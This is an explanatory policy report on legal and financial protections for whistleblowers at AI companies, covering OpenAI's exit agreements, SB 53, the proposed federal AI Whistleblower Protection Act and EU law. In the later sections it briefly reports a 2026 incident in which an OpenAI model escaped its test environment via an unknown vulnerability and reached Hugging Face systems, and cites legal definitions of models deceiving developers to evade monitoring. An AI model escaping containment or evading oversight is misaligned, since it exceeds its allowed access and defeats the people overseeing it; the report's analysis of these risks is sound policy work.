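# Protecting whistleblowers and dissenting engineers in technology firms: law, money and the cost of speaking out

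## What a technology employee risks by objecting or disclosing

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. In technology firms that insider is often an engineer or researcher, because the people who build and test a system usually learn of its faults before customers or officials do. Speaking up exposes them to retaliation, which is harm an employer does to a worker for reporting or objecting, such as dismissal, demotion, harassment, a lawsuit or blacklisting. Regulators and workers in finance, nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight have dealt with this problem for decades. Since 2024 much of the argument has centred on the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers in SB 53, a 2025 California law on AI safety.

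Governments also have an interest in protecting whistleblowers, since they know little about what happens inside these companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower protections among the key instruments for increasing transparency. Reformers want stronger laws against retaliation. Some also want defence funds to pay whistleblowers' legal fees and sometimes their living, health or security costs. Some want funding for other work for people who refuse a project on moral grounds. Companies tend to prefer internal channels for raising concerns, such as a hotline, a compliance office or a board committee.

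### Dissent, refusal and disclosure

An employee who believes a project is dangerous can argue against it inside the firm, refuse to work on it, or tell an outsider such as a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, has documented examples of each.

Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics at Google, argued her case inside the company. A manager had approved her research, but executives blocked its publication and pushed her out. A few organisations try to prevent this with a formal dissent procedure, a written process that requires someone other than the manager concerned to record, review and answer a technical disagreement.

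Jack Poulson resigned from Google after spending about a month asking for clarification about Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine that the company was covertly building for China. He was a conscientious objector, a worker who refuses to take part in a project on moral grounds, whether or not they disclose anything. He later campaigned publicly against Dragonfly. Frances Haugen, by contrast, disclosed internal Facebook documents on the harm the company knew its products caused. AIWI credits her testimony with shaping the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act.

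Objecting internally tends to lead to disclosing externally. In all six of AIWI's named cases, the person tried internal channels before going outside the company. All six cases also led to some change at the company, but this is weak evidence of the usual result, because disclosures that achieve nothing seldom become well known. Three of the six people founded organisations, and one still works for the company concerned. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but remains unemployed.

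The law treats objecting and disclosing differently. A protected disclosure is a report whose subject, recipient and manner meet the conditions a law sets before it forbids retaliation. Such laws often apply a test of reasonable belief, which protects whistleblowers even if their report proves wrong, as long as a person with the same knowledge could have believed it. They are stricter about who receives the report. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, who explained that existing law protects Californian whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone within their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. A conscientious objector who reports nothing to anyone has made no disclosure for such a law to protect.

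### Employment at will, contracts and shares

Most private-sector employees in the United States work at will, which means their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason that no law or contract forbids. An engineer fired after reporting a problem therefore has to find a law that covers the report and prove that the report led to the firing. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe the case of a senior safety executive at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The company fired her in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. It said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and denied any link to her objections. She denies the accusation. Colleagues considering whether to object themselves cannot tell which account is true.

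Contracts further restrict what employees can say. A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), covers information such as code, designs and business plans. Technology companies routinely ask employees to sign one on their first day, and they do have trade secrets to protect. In a non-disparagement agreement, the worker promises not to criticise the company, often in return for severance pay or shares. This promise can extend to facts that are already public. Either kind of agreement can silence people even if a court would refuse to enforce it. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) notes that the threat of a lawsuit may discourage someone who would eventually win it.

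Many employers also impose forced arbitration, under which workers agree in advance to take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Sayidali and colleagues list these clauses among the ways companies keep disputes out of view. This secrecy makes it hard for workers with a complaint to find out how earlier complaints turned out.

Employees also have equity at stake. Technology firms pay a large part of their staff's income in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, in stages as they continue to work there. People who leave normally give up their unvested equity. Vested equity is already earned, and most employees think of it like last month's salary. They can sell it on the market if the company is listed, but at a private company they have to wait for a stock-market listing or a tender offer, in which the company arranges for staff to sell their shares.

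Employees can have a lot of equity at stake. Fortune (2026) put average stock-based pay at OpenAI at $1.5 million per employee. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reported that the company was dropping its rule that new staff work six months before any equity vests, so newcomers now have something to lose sooner. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months to start a business, not in protest. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he held about $700,000 in shares, a huge proportion of his net worth, and could not sell them until some time after the company's stock-market listing.

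### The OpenAI exit agreements

In May 2024, Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

Daniel Kokotajlo had declined. He joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned two years later, having lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans). TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million. In a discussion started by the user simeon_c on the web forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo estimated that it made up about 85% of his family's net worth, counting the equity itself. On those figures, losing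 it would have left the family with roughly $350,000 out of $2.35 million.

He wrote that he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he did not yet know what he would say and was unsure whether the sacrifice was worth it. The sacrifice let him keep the right to express opinions in public, but it gave him no right to reveal what he had seen, because the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still applied.

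On 22 May Vox published a second report by Piper, with leaked documents that showed how OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign exit agreements. A separation letter gave them 60 days to sign a general release of claims or forfeit their vested units. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days, and when former employees asked for another week or two to consult a lawyer, OpenAI's representatives resisted and warned them about their equity. One man refused the first agreement and took legal advice. The company then changed its approach and told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept his shares but had no way to sell them while the company stayed private. The founding documents of the holding company that managed the equity also allowed OpenAI, at its sole discretion, to reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed.

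Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known of the provision. Piper found his signature on the holding company's documents, dated April 2023. In a memo on 23 May, described by NBC Los Angeles (2024), OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not the person had signed. It dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from the old ones, except where the promise was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered most past employees. The memo's terms also covered Kokotajlo's units, but he had made his decision believing they were gone.

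Press coverage caused this retreat, without any court ruling or change in the law. A year later, Bullock and Arnold noted that any other AI company could still rely on the legal position that had let OpenAI propose such terms.

### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo then joined others in a public appeal to the AI companies on 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of the thirteen signatories were present or former OpenAI employees, and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

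Their legal complaint was that the usual whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while no law yet covered many of the dangers that worried them. They asked companies for four commitments:

- to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism through vested equity
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
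- to let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, with protection for trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last request is the most contentious, and the signatories limited it. They accepted that employees should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists.

Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap in the law with a hypothetical company whose own tests show that a new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff consider flimsy, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. It is highly uncertain whether any of this is unlawful. When Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025, it was doubtful that an employee fired for confidentially reporting the results to a government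 agency would have had any legal recourse. SB 53 has since closed part of this gap in California, and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close more of it.

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute over their contacts outside the company. It reportedly did so after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.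 Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch (2026) repeated his account in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah.

Nobody outside the company has established what the researchers shared, so it would be premature to call the firings retaliation. But on Bullock's reading of the law, a disclosure to a private safety group would not have been protected, however serious its content. Whether or not the firings were justified, they affected colleagues. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that former co-workers had become afraid to speak and could no longer tell what was allowed.

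### The decision to disclose

A simple calculation can represent what such a person has to weigh. Disclosure is worthwhile, by the person's own lights, if

p × V > q × L + C

p is the chance that someone acts on the report, and V is the value the person places on that action, measured as the most money they would give up to bring it about. q is the chance of retaliation, L is the loss it would cause, and C is the burden the person bears whether or not retaliation follows, such as legal advice, lost time and strain. Strictly, p should count only how much the report raises the chance of action. If a colleague would raise the same alarm anyway, p is close to zero, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody reports the problem.

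In a hypothetical case with plausible numbers, p is 30%, V is $1 million, q is 40%, L is $1.5 million in lost pay and shares, and C is $60,000. The left side comes to $300,000 and the right side to $660,000. The left side is $360,000 too low, so the engineer stays silent. The table, whose figures are all illustrative, changes one assumption at a time. A whistleblower reward is usually a share of the penalty that the report leads to, so it counts only when the report succeeds.

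| Measure | Terms it changes | Illustrative new values | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | −$360,000 |
| Stronger law | Lowers q and L | q 25%, L $1.2 million | −$60,000 |
| Defence fund | Lowers C and part of L | C $10,000, L $1.3 million | −$230,000 |
| Money for other work | Lowers L | L $1 million | −$160,000 |
| Reward | Adds a payment to V | $800,000 on success | −$120,000 |
| Internal channel that works | Raises p, lowers q | p 40%, q 30% | −$110,000 |
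| Internal channel that buries reports | Lowers p | p 10% | −$560,000 |

No single measure is enough for this engineer, but the law and the defence fund together would leave a surplus of $40,000. This result depends on the numbers chosen, especially V. An engineer who valued a successful report at $2 million would start only $60,000 short, and any measure in the table except the bad internal channel would then be enough. Policy can therefore matter most for people who are already close to speaking out.

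Averages also understate the deterrent when a single loss would take most of what a family owns. If Kokotajlo's family, with its $2.35 million, faced a 40% chance of losing $2 million, the average loss would be $800,000. Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each halving of wealth hurts as much as the one before. On that assumption, the gamble would be as bad as a certain loss of about $1.25 million. His real position was worse, because the exit papers had made the loss nearly certain, moving about $2 million from L to C.

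In the LessWrong discussion, simeon_c suggested raising money to repay part of what Kokotajlo had lost, both to reward him and to encourage others to refuse. This would lower L for the people repaid. Another participant thought a lawsuit might do more, since a ruling that OpenAI could not take back vested equity would reassure every former employee, including those who never heard of a fund. Such a precedent would lower q for everyone in the same position.

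Anonymity also lowers q, but the whistleblower cannot know in advance by how much. One of the sixteen anonymous disclosures that AIWI collected, from February 2026, concerns OpenAI's security team, which had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, documents and email. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal records and work out which employees had seen the information.

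A conscientious objector who discloses nothing gains by having no part in the project. That gain is certain from the day the person stops working on it, because it does not depend on anyone acting on a report. The loss is the job and any unvested shares. There is no disclosure to reward, and a defence fund has little to pay for unless the employer sues. Money for other work is the measure that directly affects this choice.

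## The case for stronger laws against retaliation

In a statement that Senator Chuck Grassley's office released, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that people in the AI industry have firsthand knowledge of practices that may endanger the public. He wants stronger laws so that fear of retaliation doesn't silence them.

The supporters' second argument, made in the Right to Warn letter, is that most American whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking, while many AI dangers involve no lawbreaking. They want the law to protect warnings of serious danger even when no one has broken the law.

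In *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes whistleblower laws as a cheap way for governments to gather information. These laws have unusually wide support, perhaps because they do not dictate how a company builds its models. Some prominent opponents of SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, approved of an early draft of SB 53. Three Republican and three Democratic senators sponsor the main federal proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

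Sayidali and colleagues also argue that lawmakers could act on AI before a disaster, because they already know how companies have kept their staff quiet. Congress wrote its main protections for financial whistleblowers only after the Enron fraud and the 2008 financial crisis.

### Reports of lawbreaking and reports of danger

No single federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries and subjects, including railways, food and workplace safety, but none for AI. AI engineers therefore depend mainly on state law. Most companies that develop frontier models are headquartered in California, so the most important provision is section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code.

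Section 1102.5 works well for reports of lawbreaking. It forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a breach of any federal, state or local law. The report can go to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. But the section does not cover warnings about dangers that break no law, or contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. Courts can also forbid dismissals that violate a state's public policy, but it is hard to predict when they will.

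Some other laws protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act has used this standard for government employees for decades. Illinois applies it to employees in general, and New York has a similar rule that also covers contractors. An engineer in Chicago or New York can therefore report some dangers with legal protection that a colleague in San Francisco would not have.

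The two adjectives exclude vague fears. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. An employee who wrote that AI might one day escape human control would probably fail this test, but one who sent in logs showing that a named model had found a way out of its test system would have a much better chance. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic.

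### What SB 53 added

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) helps employees of frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

The first protection is indirect. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and forbids them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. Breaking any of these rules violates California law, so section 1102.5 protects employees who report it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* considers this the law's major success. Employees now have legal protection when they tell the authorities that a company's public account of its safety work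 is false.

SB 53 also protects some warnings about dangers that break no law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

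- by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The threshold depends on the size of the possible harm, not the expected loss. Suppose one engineer sees a 1% chance that a model will cause $20 billion of damage, and another sees a 90% chance that a different model will cause $300 million. The second risk has the higher expected loss, $270 million compared with $200 million, but only the first engineer's warning can qualify. Even then, a court would have to accept that a 1% risk is "foreseeable and material", and SB 53 sets no minimum probability for that standard.

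The definition's other conditions exclude some dangers no matter how large they are. Writing about an early draft, LawAI gave the example of a model that provides excellent instructions for terrorist attacks with conventional explosives, and the enacted law has the same gap. The definition also excludes cyberattacks that a human directs. It might also exclude a model that threatened hundreds of lives through separate failures at different times, since no single incident would kill more than 50 people.

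Only a "covered employee" can use this protection, meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include model theft that leads to injury or loss, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this clearly increases catastrophic risk. Depending on how broadly the definition is read, it could cover everyone who works on information security or only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. Courts may have to decide, and until they do, an engineer who trains models and discovers a danger by accident cannot know whether the law applies. This uncertainty keeps the chance of retaliation (q in the earlier calculation) high for people whom the law might protect.

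Critics think the legislature conceded too much. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. LawAI's guide supports the point about eligibility, since the early draft it reviewed also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers. The legislature did broaden protection in one respect, by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50. *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) still credited the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights.

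The law's indirect protection is real and extends to every employee of the companies it covers, so "illusion" is too strong a word for the law as a whole. But it fairly describes the protection an ordinary engineer or a contractor gets when they want to report a danger that breaks no law. The law may also cover few companies. In January 2026, Institute for Law & AI researchers could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as a large one.

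The penalties for retaliation are weak too. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. A lawsuit by the whistleblower is a more serious threat. SB 53 lets a court temporarily halt retaliation while the case continues, and the court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal.

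Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported. Officers and directors receive the reports every quarter, except any officer or director whom a report accuses. An employee can use the channel in good faith, but is protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their belief, which is a harder test. SB 53 does not explicitly stop a company from trying to find out who made an anonymous report.

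SB 53 can reduce the personal risk of reporting, but it does much less to increase the chance that someone acts on the report. California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risk.

California's approach has nonetheless inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). New York's governor signed the state's law in December 2025, and CalMatters (2025) reported plans to rewrite much of it to match California's wording. Where these laws turn safety promises into legal duties, an employee who reports a broken promise is reporting a violation of the law, the easiest kind of report to protect.

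### The federal bill and the European directive

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at any business that pays them, with no computing threshold. These workers could report a breach of federal law involving AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report a security lapse that might let someone steal or otherwise acquire an advanced AI system. Permitted recipients would include members of Congress, who may not be covered by SB 53's undefined phrase "federal authority".

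The bill would also stop employers from using contracts, including forced arbitration agreements, to remove these rights. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), Senator Chris Coons's office presented the bill as an answer to severance and confidentiality agreements that discourage people from talking to the federal government.

Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill allows up to six years to sue, but its complaint procedure comes from federal aviation law, which allows only 90 days to make the first complaint. The bill sets no other deadline for that complaint, so the six years may be of little use to someone who learns about the law late.

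Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and the U.S. Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons gave the proposal its best chance of a vote by offering nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress had not completed the defence bill by early December. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections, though Sayidali and colleagues consider the Grassley bill stronger.

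The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It does not protect reports of danger that do not involve such a breach, but it covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen. It also protects a wider group of people than any of the American laws, including volunteers, shareholders and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work.

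| | Labor Code 1102.5 | SB 53's protection for covered employees | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | EU Directive, applied to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Present and former employees and contractors | Workers, contractors, volunteers, shareholders, managers and former staff; also helpers and relatives |
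| Subjects | Any breach of law | Catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53's transparency rules | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses | Actual or very likely breaches of the AI Act |
| Recipients | Government agencies; managers and colleagues able to act | State Attorney General; federal authorities; managers and covered colleagues able to act | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress; managers and colleagues able to act | Internal channels and public authorities; the public under certain conditions |
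| Belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds |
| Burden of proof | Worker shows that the report contributed to the punishment; employer must then prove it would have done the same anyway | Same | Same | Worker shows a report and a detriment; employer must prove that it had other grounds |
| Gag clauses and arbitration | Bars company policies that prevent reports | Bars policies and contracts that prevent reports; no rule on arbitration | Overrides contracts that waive its rights, including forced arbitration | Overrides waivers, including forced arbitration |
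| Remedies | Damages, legal fees, court orders; fine of up to $10,000 | Same | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages, legal fees | Compensation and interim relief; each country sets penalties |

The burden of proof is similar in the three American columns. The worker must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment, though it need not be the only one. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. This demanding standard helps workers who have no access to the company's internal discussions.

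### One warning under each law

In 2026 an OpenAI model under cybersecurity evaluation escaped from its test environment. It exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and told the government.

A hypothetical case shows where the laws differ. An engineer in San Francisco builds isolated test systems for a large frontier developer. Before a test, she finds a server that would give the model a route to the internet, and earlier results suggest that the model could exploit it. Her manager closes that route but refuses to delay the test to look for others. She sends a federal agency a warning with the test plan attached. The model has not escaped, and the company has broken no law. Three weeks later, the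 company fires her, citing poor performance.

Section 1102.5 alone would not protect her, because she has reported no breach of law. Her position would change if the company had promised in its safety framework to check for such routes before every test. SB 53 requires the framework to cover catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight. If the company had broken that promise, it would have broken the law, and section 1102.5 would protect her report. A careful lawyer would therefore read the framework before advising her to write to anyone.

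She probably counts as a covered employee under SB 53's protection for catastrophic risk, because her job is to contain models. A colleague who trained the model and noticed the same server might not. Evading the developer's control is one of the three listed pathways, but she must also have reasonable cause to believe that an escape could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. SB 53 does not protect her if she expects the model to break into a few companies and cause $100 million of damage, but it might if she has evidence that the model could disable several hospitals.

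The federal bill would suit her better because she has identified a specific danger and need not show that it would be catastrophic. The company would argue that it had responded appropriately, since her manager closed the route. She would answer that one repair was inadequate when nobody had looked for other routes. The bill protects her if her belief was reasonable, even if the company's response later proves to have been adequate. She might also argue that the open route was a security lapse, because if the model could copy itself to an outside server, someone else could acquire it there. The bill sets no minimum level of harm for security lapses.

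To win, she would have to show that the report contributed to her dismissal, and the three-week gap would help. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Poor performance reviews from before the warning would count for much more than reviews written afterwards.

If she had worked in New York or Illinois, general state law might already have protected her, provided a court accepted that the danger was substantial and specific. EU rules could protect an engineer in the same company's Paris office. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If the engineer had reasonable grounds to believe that the test was very likely to breach this duty, the Directive would protect them for reporting it to the responsible authority.

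The European case suggests that lawmakers could also protect such warnings by making the danger itself illegal. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). If Congress required developers to contain models during tests, the San Francisco engineer could report a suspected breach of federal law, and section 1102.5 would cover her without any change to whistleblower law. However, this only works for dangers that lawmakers have foreseen, while the danger standard also covers unforeseen ones.

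### Trade secrets and weak claims

The main objection to a broader law is that it could expose trade secrets. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a rival's engineer and obtain the rival's methods under the cover of whistleblowing. Developers would have less reason to invest in research that competitors could soon copy. Public disclosure could also help criminals or hostile governments reproduce a harmful capability.

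The Institute for Law & AI accepts this objection and proposes that a law could protect a broad range of warnings as long as they went to a designated government office that could handle secrets safely. SB 53 has some safeguards of this kind. It exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law and requires officials to strongly consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. Restricting reports to one office answers most of the companies' concern about commercial secrets, but it makes the whistleblower depend on that office's competence and willingness to act.

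Whistleblowers who disclose trade secrets may still lack protection. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer who attached a test plan to her warning suspected no violation, so the immunity might not cover her. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects only a "lawful act", so an employer could argue that it did not protect her from dismissal because disclosing the plan was unlawful. Congress could close this gap by extending the immunity to confidential reports of substantial and specific danger.

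Employers may also fear weak or tactical claims. An employee who expects to lose their job for poor work could first send a regulator a safety warning, then call the dismissal retaliation. This worry is reasonable because employers bear a heavy burden of proof, and a company might keep a poor performer to avoid a lawsuit. The law already contains some defences. The employee needs facts that would support a reasonable belief, the danger must be specific, and a company that recorded the performance problems before the warning has good evidence. SB 53's high threshold would exclude more weak claims, but also serious warnings about harms below it, and it would deter people who cannot estimate the damage.

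### Amendments from AIWI and CARMA

The most detailed proposals for improving the federal bill come from AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a research and policy group. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to pass the bill, ideally with changes. They overlap heavily with the bill's other critics. Koch, AIWI's founder, also co-wrote the LawAI analysis of SB 53 and the article by Sayidali and colleagues, so agreement among these three works is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

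Their first change would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". No other federal whistleblower law contains this condition, and they fear that employers would use any response, however superficial, as a defence. The bill's test of reasonable belief reduces the problem but does not remove it. Someone who discovers a grave danger and goes straight to a regulator has no failure to report, because the company has not had a chance to respond. Deleting the phrase would protect that person with little downside, since the danger would still have to be substantial and specific.

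They would also protect reports of breaches of state AI laws. As the bill stands, an employee who tells a federal agency that a company has broken SB 53 has not reported a breach of federal law. One further addition would protect people who help a colleague make a report, and another would protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state AI law. The second would help some conscientious objectors, but not an engineer who refuses lawful work on moral grounds.

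Another amendment, proposed by Gitau and colleagues, would extend protection to outside testers by covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. AI companies give independent organisations access to unreleased models, often through unpaid partnerships. A researcher at such an organisation might discover that the company has reported test results selectively, but is neither its employee nor its contractor. The company can punish the tester by withdrawing access. Independent researchers who test public models without an agreement would still not be covered.

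#### Silence before anyone reports

The bill would stop a company from enforcing a gag clause against a whistleblower. But the US Government Accountability Office found in March 2026 that broad confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. Gitau and colleagues therefore want to ban the agreements themselves. Their model is Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. The rule forbids companies to impede reports to the SEC, and the SEC can act even if no employee has kept quiet. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. Companies still write such clauses, so a ban would probably reduce the problem without ending it.

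Foreign employees have another reason to stay silent. Many work in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so dismissal can end their right to stay. Under the proposed amendment, withdrawing a visa petition in response to a protected report would count as retaliation. A worker who made a credible case could receive permission to work and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. Workers need this protection early because compensation several years later is little help to someone who has already had to leave.

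#### Money, penalties and speed

The bill provides for double back pay but does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues think its current wording probably covers lost vested equity and perhaps unvested equity, but courts have disagreed about how to treat shares in such cases. They would have the bill name equity explicitly. They estimate that median pay for engineers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity.

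An engineer on that pay, half of it in equity, would lose about $1.1 million over two years out of work. If a court doubled only the cash half, the award would also be about $1.1 million and would replace the lost pay. But if the company had also cancelled $2 million in vested shares, and the court refused to count them, the award would cover just over a third of the total loss. The amendment would therefore help most in cases like Kokotajlo's, where the company threatens savings as well as future income.

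The bill contains no fine for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose up to $10,000 per violation for an individual and up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for an organisation. A company with revenue of $5 billion could face a fine of $50 million, 5,000 times California's maximum. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the victim had reported a substantial and specific danger. Protecting such reports is the bill's main purpose, so the heavier penalty would apply to the typical case. The criminal penalties are the proposal most likely to lose the bill support, and the civil fine would provide much of the same deterrence.

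Two other amendments would help whistleblowers earlier in a case. The first would presume that any punishment within 90 days of a protected report was retaliation, unless the employer proved otherwise. California already has such a rule. In the hypothetical case, the engineer would no longer have to show that her warning contributed to a dismissal three weeks later. The second would let a court intervene while the case was in progress, as SB 53 does, so that she might keep her job and her access to evidence.

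#### Going public

The last amendment would protect some disclosures to the press, researchers or the public. Whistleblowers would qualify if they had already reported and nobody took adequate action within a reasonable time, if they reasonably believed that a serious danger was imminent, or if they reasonably believed that official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. The amendment would not cover classified information. The EU Directive has similar conditions, but Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that American law has no precedent for protecting employees who go directly to the public.

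The third situation is the hardest to limit. At a company with a record of punishing critics, almost any employee could reasonably expect retaliation and so could go to the press first. Companies would object that this lets one person's judgement override their control of sensitive information. A narrower version could cover only failed reports and imminent danger, and protect disclosure of only the information needed to explain the danger. The engineer could still go to the press if the federal agency ignored her warning.

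## The case for paying whistleblowers' costs during an investigation

A whistleblower who wins a retaliation case can recover lost pay and often legal fees, but the money may arrive years after the dismissal. Supporters of defence funds argue that the right to recover it is worth little to someone who cannot pay a lawyer or the rent in the meantime.

*Whistleblowers* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, reports on a survey of Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) employees who had settled retaliation complaints. Nine of the 21 who completed the survey had waited between two and six years. One had heard that the department would "run up my legal fees", and settled when they could no longer afford them. Another said that the department had dragged out negotiations until their unemployment benefits expired. GAO warns that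 these answers do not represent all VA whistleblowers, and they give only one side, but an employer that can afford a long dispute has an obvious reason to delay.

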